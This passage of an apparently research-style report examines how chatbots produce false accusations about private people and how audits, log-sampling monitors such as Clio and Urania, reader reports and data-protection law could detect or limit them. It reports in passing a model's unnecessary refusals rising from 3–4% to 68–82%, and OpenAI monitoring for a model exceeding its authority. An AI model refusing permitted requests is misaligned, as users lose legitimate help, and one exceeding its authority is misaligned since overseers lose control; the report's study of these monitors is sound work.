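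Participants considered 4% of the outputs to be privacy violations and felt neutral about 68%. Yet 72% of participants wanted AI models to erase or correct personal data that the models generate about them. The participants were mostly young and male, and had signed up for paid online studies, so other groups might feel differently. The result still suggests that many people want a way to correct AI statements about them, even when the statements they have seen do not bother them.

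People who find a false statement through a self-audit also need evidence that the provider will accept. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted recommended that LMP2 record the time, the model version, the prompts and how reliably the statement appears. The lawyer also suggested that users repeat the prompts in the ordinary chatbot and save a shareable link. OpenAI asks for such links when someone requests a correction, but LMP2 cannot supply one because it queries the model through a programming interface (API) instead of the ChatGPT website.

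### A developer's test for defamation

The pre-release test of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 used an invented lawsuit and requests for biographies to check directly for false and damaging statements about private people. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that the model refused to write all but a few of the biographies, and that those few came with disclaimers or gave too little detail for a reader to reasonably connect them with a real person.

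The testers questioned the model by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The model was less likely to reject the lawsuit in Serbian, a language with little training text. In a separate test of health advice, it consistently warned users about harmful claims except in Serbian. This weakness, which an audit in English alone would have missed, may therefore affect the model's safeguards in general and not only its statements about people.

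The report does not state how many names or prompts the testers used, or how many false statements they found. Without these counts, it is hard to interpret the finding that the model almost always rejected the lawsuit in the other languages. Ten answers without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%, while 1,000 would lower the limit to about 0.3%. The developers say that Apertus improves on other commonly used open models but give no comparative figures.

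The high refusal rate may partly reflect general caution. On a separate test of unnecessary refusals, the smaller version of Apertus refused 4% of prompts after its first stage of fine-tuning and 82% at release. The larger version's rate rose from 3% to 68%. Some of those prompts should be refused, so the increase is more informative than the exact percentages. A model that refuses many borderline requests protects the physiotherapist, but a business that downloads Apertus can retrain it to refuse less often. The developers tested versions of the model with its refusals removed for risks involving weapons and several other kinds of deliberate misuse, but they do not list defamation among those tests.

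OpenAI's PersonQA has roughly the opposite strengths, since it produces error rates but covers only public facts. A better developer test would combine both sets of strengths by publishing counts of serious false accusations against private people, broken down by language and type of question.

### Election candidates

Outside groups can run name audits without a provider's help, and several have done so before elections. Candidates are convenient subjects because their names are on public lists, there is plenty of information to check answers against, and voters have reason to ask about them. Many candidates for regional office are also much less famous than the people in most laboratory tests.

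In 2023, the nonprofits AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, before elections in Switzerland and the German states of Hesse and Bavaria. The Decoder reports that they sent their questions through Swiss and German internet connections and matched the language and location settings to local voters. Experts from each place checked the answers to more than 1,000 prompts. AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections* reports that a third of the answers contained factual errors and that the chatbot gave evasive answers 40% of the time. Helming, in *Microsoft's Bing Chat*, puts the error rate at nearly 30%.

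Bing Chat's answers included invented scandals about candidates, sometimes attributed to real sources. Neither summary gives the number of these errors. The two groups told Microsoft about some of the problems, and Microsoft said it had made improvements. The groups had completed all four steps to discovery, including telling a company that could act, but the chatbot was still inventing controversies when they tested it again a month later.

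In August 2024, AlgorithmWatch and the research company CASM Technology ran a larger audit before three more German state elections. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) describes 512 prompts and 107,021 answers from Gemini, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT. Each model gave an average of about 52 answers per prompt, enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. The auditors sorted answers into categories that included "refusal", "inaccurate" and "harmful". The "harmful" category covered misleading or untrue statements that damage a person's reputation, such as an invented scandal. Separating harmful answers from inaccurate ones is useful in any name audit, but Marsh's article does not report how many answers fell into each category.

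Google objected that the auditors had used Gemini's API, whereas most people use the app or website. Google said that it could not reproduce the answers there, and that in its own tests Gemini blocked election questions as intended. This is a fair criticism of any claim about what ordinary voters saw. But audits should test both the API and the consumer versions, because other companies build products on these APIs, and a landlord who buys a tenant report might receive an answer without the consumer app's safeguards.

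Audits in 2026 found very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) summarises a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that four chatbots gave false or misleading information before Brazil's elections.

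Other tests found much better results. States United's *AI and Elections* asked ChatGPT and Google AI common voter questions, including who was running for office, and found that accuracy was improving but answers were often incomplete and inconsistent. CyberScoop, apparently describing the same study, reports that error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primary elections for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. Leaving out a candidate may lose that person votes, but an audit that counted only false statements would miss the omission.

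The range from zero to 48% probably reflects differences in the questions and in the definition of an error as much as differences between chatbots. The figures cover election information in general, so they do not measure how often a chatbot invents a scandal about a candidate, and they apply even less to people who have never run for office.

### Auditing private people

Unlike a candidate, the physiotherapist has not chosen to enter public life. If her professional association includes her in an audit without asking her, the audit may cause a chatbot to generate a new accusation, and the association would then hold a copy of it. Publishing the answer as an example would spread the accusation. The association could reduce these risks by publishing only totals and deleting the answers after checking them, but it could no longer show her what the chatbot had produced.

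Asking for consent solves part of this problem and also provides ground truth. The physiotherapist can say that she has no fraud conviction and can agree in advance to hear about any accusation. However, volunteers may not be typical, because people with something in their past might stay away and people who already suspect a problem might be especially keen to join. An audit of volunteers can find errors about them, but it gives a less reliable estimate of the error rate for everyone else.

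Synthetic names avoid most of the consent problem. If a chatbot describes the criminal record of someone who does not exist, the auditor knows the record is invented, and no one is harmed. These names work well for measuring fabrication. To measure conflation, however, the auditor needs names that resemble those of people with real convictions, and some of the similar names will belong to private individuals. Wang and Song excluded control names shared with notable people, but a remaining name could still belong to, say, a physiotherapist in a small town.

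A self-audit raises fewer questions about consent but still sends the subject's name to the provider. Staufer and Morehouse keep the correct answers in the user's browser, except for the first two letters of each, and do not store names themselves. They acknowledge that their method does not protect participants from the company that runs the model. A question such as "Was she convicted of fraud?" also puts her name and the accusation together in the provider's records. Before starting, users should turn off any setting that lets the provider train on their conversations. Running an open model on her own computer would keep the question private but would not test the chatbot the landlord used.

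The same tool could help people investigate others. LMP2 requires users to promise that they will not look up anyone else, but they could easily break that promise. The concern is weaker if the tool only reveals what a landlord could already learn by typing a tenant's name into a chatbot. It is more serious if the tool finds sensitive information that an ordinary question would not produce, or displays a guess about someone's sexual orientation with a confidence score beside it.

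The greater problem with self-audits is how much work the potential victim has to do. Testing all 50 LMP2 features on one model would take at least 5,250 prompts, none of which would cover whether she is a reliable tenant. She would need to repeat the audit on other chatbots and after each major update. Software can automate the prompts, but she still has to know that it exists, read the results and pursue any corrections. People who already suspect that something is wrong are the most likely to do this.

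Professional associations, consumer groups or regulators could take over much of this work. An association could ask models about members who opted in, compare any accusations in the answers with its disciplinary records, and contact members who were repeatedly accused falsely. It could easily catch an invented suspension, but would find it harder to check claims its records don't cover, such as those about debts or behaviour towards neighbours.

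Even a large, well-run audit might use the wrong questions. The landlord could paste in an email from the physiotherapist and ask whether she sounds trustworthy, in a conversation that already contains his doubts about other applicants. Staufer and colleagues add that chatbots with web search may give different answers to the same prompt as the search results change. Their tool also works only in English and the Latin alphabet. Auditors can make their tests more realistic by collecting questions from landlords and employers and using the same products and settings. They cannot know how closely their tests match the questions people ask about her, because those questions are in readers' accounts and providers' logs.

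## Sampling real conversations to find false statements

A provider can learn what readers ask from its logs. These may contain the landlord's question about the physiotherapist, the rental application he pasted in, the web pages the model retrieved and the answer he read. They may also show the consequence for her, if he then asked the chatbot to write an email turning her down.

A *sampling monitor* checks a sample of these real conversations for a particular kind of error. Unlike a name audit, it could show a provider whom readers ask about, how they phrase their questions and what answers they received. The provider could also share typical wordings, without the names, so outside auditors could make their tests more realistic.

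### How often people ask about named people

None of the main studies of chatbot use seems to report what share of conversations concern a named person, let alone a private one.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) sorted real ChatGPT messages into 24 topics. The most common was "specific information", which combines facts about people, places and things. Together with shopping and recipes, it made up 21.3% of messages. The landlord's question might not be counted there, because a request to summarise a pasted application could count as writing help. ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so if even 1 in 1,000 concerned a private person, that would be over 2.5 million a day.

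Outside researchers can use two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. *WildChat* (2024) notes that many prompts concern politics, including a question about Barack Obama and Donald Trump. *WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) classified the requests in 3,000 English WildChat conversations, leaving out mathematics and coding. About 33.5% sought information, 18.8% involved creative writing and 15.8% involved editing, but there was no separate category for questions about people. Between 18% and 51% of the conversations contained factual claims worth checking, depending on the method. Many of these claims came up in creative writing or editing, so a user could receive a false statement about someone without having asked for facts.

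Other studies measure something slightly different. *Trust No Bot* (2024) ran a detector over WildChat to find personal information that users had disclosed. Such a detector can find a name but can't determine whether the user is asking about that person or editing their own CV. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) found that users of an earlier social chatbot brought up a topic with a rarely viewed Wikipedia page in 8% of conversations, but those topics included places and things as well as people.

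Counting the names in WildChat would not reliably show how many conversations concern a real, private, named person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that the later part of an expanded version contains huge numbers of templated prompts, some of which ask the model to pick out names from a text. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users were probably more technically skilled than average, and notes that heavy users dominate the collection. WildChat's users had also agreed to share their chats publicly, which might deter a landlord from looking up an applicant. A provider could get a much better figure by having a model label a few thousand random conversations from its own logs according to whether they concern such a person.

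### Tools that look for common patterns

Providers already have tools for studying conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the one that Anthropic uses. It works in five main steps:

1. Anthropic's model Claude reads each conversation and extracts features such as its language and topic. It also writes a summary of at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names and all other proper nouns.
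2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar summaries together.
3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A further check by Claude removes any description that still contains private information.

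Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations, and it assigned 94% of them to the right broad topic. On a similar set about harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly. They also measured how much private information remained after Clio processed a sample of 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. After the summary step, the figure was about 1.5%, and the final descriptions contained no such details.

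Clio might reduce the landlord's conversation to "the user asked for help assessing a rental applicant" and group it with hundreds of others. Anthropic would learn that landlords use Claude to screen tenants, but not that one of them had read a false story about fraud. The 94% accuracy figure measures whether Clio identifies the topic of a conversation, not whether the answer was true.

If the accusation survived the summary, the minimum group size would probably remove it. A thousand false accusations about different people might form a group, but one accusation about the physiotherapist would not. Tamkin and colleagues keep the number of groups secret because it could help people keep coordinated misuse too small for Clio to notice. Their cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per group. According to United Nations University, the ChatGPT study released certain results only for groups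 of at least 100 users. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. But these searches mainly target harmful behaviour by users. Claude rates how concerning each conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the examples it receives include threats of violence and possible self-harm. A calm question about a tenant with a calm but false answer could easily get the lowest score.

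Google's Urania replaces Clio's instructions to a model with a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. The software adds random noise so that its results would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing. Let *M* be the analysis, and let *x* and *x*′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For any possible set of results *E*:

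Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at three points. It groups conversations with a noisy clustering method, then adds noise to each group's size and skips any group below a cut-off. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a preset list, typically of about 200. The software then adds noise to the keyword counts and passes the most common keywords to a model, which writes a description of the group without seeing any conversations.

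Suppose the accusation against the physiotherapist formed a group of one and the cut-off was 20. At the noise setting Liu and colleagues used for group sizes, the group's chance of reaching the cut-off would be e^(−19) / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 4 in a billion. Even if it did, the keyword list would not include her name.

Stronger privacy also removes topics that are much more common. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on the LMSYS conversations. Urania captured 72% of the simplified version's topics at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. They suspect the clustering method may systematically exclude certain types of conversation. Google has since used Urania to study requests to its image generator, Nano Banana. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026)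 explains that the researchers could not view individual conversations. That protects users but would also prevent anyone from checking whether a particular answer was true.

### A monitor for false accusations

Clio's *screener* would be useful for finding false accusations. Before Clio groups conversations, it can have Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each one. Anthropic used this to pick out political conversations before the 2024 US elections. A provider could instead ask whether an answer accuses a real, named person of wrongdoing, then check each match individually. The cost would be modest, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated that extracting features from 100,000 conversations cost $45 at 2024 prices.

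A full monitor could work as follows:

1. Software finds answers that refer to a named person.
2. A model keeps those that allege a crime, misconduct or an illness.
3. The software sets aside fiction and people whose lives are well documented, so that reviewers can concentrate on people whom nobody else is likely to warn.
4. A checker compares the remaining allegations with reliable sources.
5. A human reviews the doubtful cases.
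6. The provider corrects or blocks the false statements.

The monitor can find errors only in the traffic it samples. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers and users of Claude's API from their published results. A company that generates tenant reports with an AI model would normally use an API, so a monitor with the same exclusions would miss those reports.

Language models can miss people's names, especially unusual ones. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place or a mineral. Albanir, for example, is a rare Brazilian name that resembles Albania. The models' recall was 20% to 40% lower for these names than for popular American first names. Pham and colleagues wrote the test sentences to be ambiguous, so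 ordinary answers should cause fewer mistakes, but a monitor would probably still protect people with unusual names less well. It would also have to read the question, because the answer might refer to the physiotherapist only as "the applicant".

Keeping only allegations of crime, misconduct or illness would exclude other harmful errors, such as a false statement that a physiotherapist has closed her practice, or a low tenant score reported without the false story behind it.

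The filter for fiction keeps reviewers from spending time on statements about made-up people. In one WildChat conversation quoted by Joko and colleagues, a user asked for a fake lawsuit about being punched in a park, and the model cited a law that does not exist. The claimant and defendant have placeholder names, so a monitor should not ask a reviewer to check whether the lawsuit harms them.

Setting aside well-documented people is riskier. If the landlord typed only the physiotherapist's name, the software would find newspaper reports of her namesake's trial. It might then classify the conversation as being about a well-documented criminal and discard the conflation it was meant to catch. The software should therefore set a conversation aside only if details such as age, occupation or town also match the documented person. The provider should still check some answers about public figures,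 since Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert despite being well known.

Software that checks the allegations faces the same difficulties as in laboratory tests, especially with conflations and private people. Even the list of claims to check depends on the tool. When Joko and colleagues ran two claim-extraction methods on the same 3,000 conversations, one produced 31,108 claims and the other 90,797.

Human reviewers would have to reject many mistaken flags. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts examined 606 automatic flags. They found 284 real hallucinations and 235 mistakes by the checker, and the rest reflected differences between sources or versions of the guidelines. These experts could consult official guidelines, whereas a reviewer looking into the physiotherapist's past would have far less information to check against.

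The cardiology study also suggests a way to prioritise reviews. Items that the checker flagged under all four test conditions were real hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged under only one. A provider could generate an answer several times and send the repeated accusations to reviewers first, but reviewers would then see rare accusations last.

The monitor may not catch the false statement about the physiotherapist until after the landlord has read it. Blocking it then protects her only from its effect on future readers, unless someone also tells the landlord it is false. Blocking one wording also may not stop the same claim from appearing in other words, as James Keene's complaints about Google suggest.

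If each of the first five steps kept 85% of the real errors that reached it, the monitor would catch only 44% of the false accusations in its sample. A provider that did not correct for these losses would report less than half the true rate. Providers could measure the losses by planting known false accusations among the sampled conversations and counting how many the monitor catches.

A provider can estimate how often its chatbot hallucinates by closely checking only some of its answers, but the estimate may miss hallucinations in the rest. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a test of a Korean financial chatbot in which human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 real answers for errors of any kind. Experts closely examined 434 of the flagged answers and classed 51.6% as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives an estimated hallucination rate of 21.9%, assuming that the 1,305 unflagged answers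 contained no hallucinations. A monitor for false accusations should also examine a random sample of the answers that its filters discard, because these are likely to include gently worded allegations and conflations.

### What providers already measure

The closest published equivalent seems to be a factual-accuracy test in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used an AI grader to look for errors in the answers. People who independently assessed the claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more errors than the people. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave 78% fewer answers with a major factual error than the earlier model o3.

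These results cover facts of every kind, so they do not show how often the models made false accusations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), an independent study of real conversations, reports a similar overall figure, with hallucinations in 163 of 400 dialogues (40.8%). It also gives rates by topic, the highest being 60% for mathematics and dates. To be useful here, a study would also need to separate answers about private people and report how serious the errors were.

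OpenAI has also sampled live answers for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. In a random sample taken after an early release of GPT-5 to some users, the rate was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying ones. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, looking for misaligned behaviour such as the model exceeding its authority. OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant computing power. A provider can therefore check a whole category of live traffic when it considers the risk serious enough, although false accusations are harder to recognise from the conversation alone.

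### Reports from readers

Readers can report errors through feedback buttons and complaint forms, and OpenAI tests new models on conversations flagged this way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on a set of flagged prompts, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain an error. These percentages don't measure how many users flagged an error, or how many noticed one but didn't report it.

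A reader has to notice an error before reporting it. In *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, Al-Sibai quotes a user who wondered how often they "just accept the wrong information as truth". If the landlord believes the story about fraud, he has no reason to report the answer, and he may even rate it highly because it seems to have saved him from a bad tenant.

Reports from readers can still find errors about individuals that random sampling would almost certainly miss. Suppose 1 in 10 readers recognises a false accusation and 1 in 10 of those reports it. Each false answer then has a 1% chance of being reported, which is 1,000 times its chance of being sampled if the provider samples 1 in 100,000 answers. The readers most likely to report it are the physiotherapist's friends, colleagues and existing patients, while landlords and employers are more likely to act on the story.

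This also makes reports a poor way to estimate the error rate. Complaints might fall because the system makes fewer false accusations, or because its false accusations have become more convincing.

Providers could add a feedback option labelled "wrong person", which would help to identify cases where the AI has conflated two people. A general "inaccurate" button does not distinguish these from other mistakes. Providers could also send reports that involve an accusation against a named person straight to a human reviewer, and use software to look for conversations in which the reader disputes an accusation, since someone who types "that isn't her" may never press a feedback button.

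## What keeping and reading logs costs in privacy

To find the false answer about the physiotherapist after the landlord has read it, a provider has to keep the landlord's conversation and let software or staff read it. The provider can't tell in advance which conversations contain false accusations, so it has to keep and read many others too.

Users have good reasons to want privacy. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says people use ChatGPT for "some of the most personal parts of their lives". Someone might ask whether a new partner has a history of violence, or how to report a manager for harassment. They could be in danger if the person they asked about found out.

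The physiotherapist needs somebody to find the accusation, but the landlord's conversation may also contain her rental application, with her income and previous addresses. Each stored copy of the accusation also gives a hacker or a curious employee another chance to read it.

Logs help a provider improve its products and catch misuse, but they cost money to store and can be used as evidence against it in court. A provider that keeps no logs has none to hand over, but it also cannot find out later who was accused in its chatbot's answers.

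### What European law limits and requires

Two principles in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit what personal data logs may contain and how long an organisation may keep it. *Data minimisation* means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of processing it. *Storage limitation* means that an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR does not ban logs or set a maximum number of days for keeping them.

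Both tests depend on the purpose. Keeping every conversation for years in case one contains a false accusation would be hard to justify. A monitor that checks a random sample within a few weeks and then deletes the sample would be much easier to defend. Article 5 also requires personal data to be accurate, so a provider could cite it as a reason to check its answers as well as to delete them. A collection of flagged accusations would need particular care because Article 10 further restricts the use of data about criminal convictions and offences.

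The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as the GDPR, requires something different.

The high-risk list includes software for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. It does not mention tenant screening by name, and it would not normally cover a general chatbot that a landlord consults. The required logs record events and need not include the full text of an answer, so they might show that a system assessed a job applicant on a certain day without preserving the false sentence it wrote about her.

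The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

### How long providers keep conversations

Outside the high-risk category, providers largely set their own retention periods. Under their rules published in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic kept a saved ChatGPT or Claude chat until the user deleted it, then normally removed it from their systems within 30 days. Google deleted saved chats in its Gemini app after 18 months unless the user chose a different period, and kept temporary chats for up to 72 hours.

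Each company made exceptions. Anthropic could keep chats for up to five years if the user let it train models on them, and for up to two years if its systems flagged them as breaking its usage rules. Google could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. OpenAI could keep deleted chats longer for legal or security reasons.

Business customers can often arrange for *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this to approved customers of their APIs, and Google's cloud service has a similar option. This protects the people whose data a business submits, but it also prevents the provider from checking past answers for errors. If a company produced a tenant report about the physiotherapist under such an agreement, the only copy would be in the files of that company or its customer.

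### How a lawsuit opened the logs

A retention policy can change suddenly if a court demands the data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs that it would normally have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, most of which had nothing to do with newspapers. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September that year, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), those logs exclude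 data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A chat that an American landlord deleted in the summer of 2025 could therefore have outlasted one that a German landlord deleted on the same day.

The next dispute was about who could read the logs. The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the company chose these at random from conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024, and excluded those of business and API customers. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

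Wang rejected that proposal in November 2025. According to the National Law Review, she found that even conversations without copied articles were relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the infringement claims. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the documents' relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

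Stein considered those interests weaker than the interests of people whose calls had been wiretapped, because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. That reasoning does not apply to the physiotherapist, because the landlord pasted her application into ChatGPT and she may not know that he did.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. In July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and misleading the court about its ability to search them. OpenAI replied in August that the organisations were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion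 seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request. In early November, the parties were also still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* notes that Anthropic was willing to hand over five million conversations in a similar case of its own. A provider that keeps conversations to look for false accusations therefore has to assume that opposing lawyers might read them for another purpose.

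Even disclosure on this scale would do little to help the physiotherapist. The 20 million conversations were about 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, according to the National Law Review. If the logs contained ten answers about her, there would be about a 5% chance that the sample included at least one. If only one of the ten accused her of fraud, there would be a 0.5% chance that the sample included it. The plaintiffs' lawyers would also be looking for newspaper text, and would have no reason to check whether she had been convicted.

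### Removing names from the logs

Providers can reduce the harm from disclosure by removing names and other identifying details, but they can easily remove too much or too little.

OpenAI removed too much when it first produced the 20 million conversations, in December 2025. Its AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. In their July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that this version still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

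Pham and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which names are not removed. They tested how well models recognise ambiguous names, such as Albanir, which resembles Albania. They also used Anthropic's published prompts to reproduce parts of Clio, the company's tool for summarising conversations, and ran this version on simulated conversations containing the same names. On average, the names remained in 3.9% of summaries for one set of conversations and 18.2% for a harder set.

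Popular American first names survived in about 7.6% of summaries in both sets, mostly because some of them, such as Austin and Virginia, are also place names. Ambiguous names survived less often than popular ones in the easier set and much more often in the harder one. Names resembling those of minerals survived 11% of the time in the easier set and 35% in the harder one, while names resembling those of organisations almost never survived.

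Clio has a later check that rates how private a description is. When Pham and colleagues ran it on summaries from the harder set that had leaked an ambiguous name, about 10% scored at least as well as the versions without the leak, compared with below 1% for popular names. They also note that the published prompt for describing groups of conversations does not tell the model to leave out private details, although Clio's developers say it does. The conversations were artificial, and Clio's minimum group size should keep most single names out of its final output, so these figures are not estimates of how often Anthropic exposes a name.

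Human reviewers would not necessarily be better than models at recognising names. Pham and colleagues surveyed 204 volunteers, who recognised 66% of a selection of ambiguous names that models often got wrong, and 97% of popular names.

Fully redacting the logs would make it impossible to check them for false accusations. If a chatbot says a physiotherapist was convicted of fraud, and the provider removes her name, town and date of birth from the log, nobody can check whether the conviction is hers. If the provider removes only her name, her profession and small town may still identify her. As a compromise, the provider could replace names with codes and give the key only to the staff who check accusations. That would protect her from casual readers of the logs, but the data would still be personal data under the GDPR.

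### Asking for a copy

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. In principle, this seems to solve the physiotherapist's problem, since she could ask OpenAI for every answer that mentions her.

*The right of access to large language models* (2024), an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, concludes that the right normally covers logged prompts and answers. Europe's data protection authorities disagree about whether a model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's authority says it does not, so the right of access would not apply to the model. But an answer that names the physiotherapist can be personal data even if the model invented its contents.

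Finding chats about a particular person is difficult in practice because providers organise chats by the account of the person who asked. If the physiotherapist has an account, OpenAI can easily send her the chats from it. To find the landlord's chats about her, it would have to search everyone else's chats for her name, including misspellings and shortened forms. It would still miss an answer that called her only "the applicant".

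OpenAI and the News Plaintiffs disagree about how hard such a search would be. In May 2025, OpenAI told the court in the copyright case that it had no system for searching a large set of ChatGPT logs for specific content, and that building one would be costly. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023 and had tools to search them. They also say OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them. If they are right, OpenAI could probably search at least its recent logs for a name, and the main objection to doing so would be its users' privacy.

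If OpenAI searched for and found the landlord's conversation, it would have to decide which of the two women the conversation was about. VISCHER's author, David Rosenthal, shares his name, profession and city with another lawyer in Zurich. He argues that if a record identifies someone only by those details, either man can in principle ask for it, and the organisation may need to ask further questions to find out which man the record is about. By the same reasoning, the physiotherapist in the fraud story could receive information about her namesake's conviction, or the namesake could receive a copy of the physiotherapist's rental application.

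OpenAI would also have to consider the landlord's privacy, because under the GDPR, giving someone a copy of their data must not adversely affect other people's rights. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people are normally entitled to know who has received their data. If those recipients include chatbot users, a successful request could identify the landlord. Article 11 might excuse OpenAI from fulfilling the request, since it does not require an organisation to collect extra information solely to identify the person making it.

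The request could also fail because of timing. An organisation has one month to reply and can extend this by two more. If the landlord had deleted his chat shortly before she made the request, the chat might be erased before the reply was due unless OpenAI preserved it.

A provider could answer the physiotherapist's request by asking the model about her instead of searching its logs. VISCHER suggests asking several times with different wording and treating details that change between answers as inventions, which the provider can leave out of its reply. This is a reasonable way to work out what a model has learned about someone, but the reply would omit an invented suspension that appeared in only one answer, and the physiotherapist needs to know about that suspension.

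She may have more success asking the business that turned her down. VISCHER expects people to start using access requests to find out what a company's employees have told its internal chatbot about them. If a letting agency rejected her, she knows whom to ask, and the agency has far fewer conversations to search, though it could withhold some material to protect its staff. This route helps much less if she does not know that a business considered her, or if the person who read the false statement was a neighbour.

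### Finding errors without keeping everything

A provider could reduce the need for logs by checking each answer before the reader sees it. The software would block unsupported accusations and discard the text, keeping only a count of the answers checked and blocked. OpenAI's filter against copied books and articles shows that a provider can screen answers as they are produced. Detecting a false accusation is harder because the software has to determine whether the claim is true as well as whether it matches an existing text. Detectors that can read a model's activity as it writes are not yet reliable enough for this. Without stored answers, outsiders would also struggle to check what the filter missed.

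ChatGPT has used a much cruder filter based on names. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, who had both complained about false statements. This filter needs no record of who asked, but it affects everyone with the same name. If OpenAI blocked the physiotherapist's name, ChatGPT could no longer falsely tell a landlord that she was a convicted fraudster, but it also couldn't tell a patient when her practice opens.

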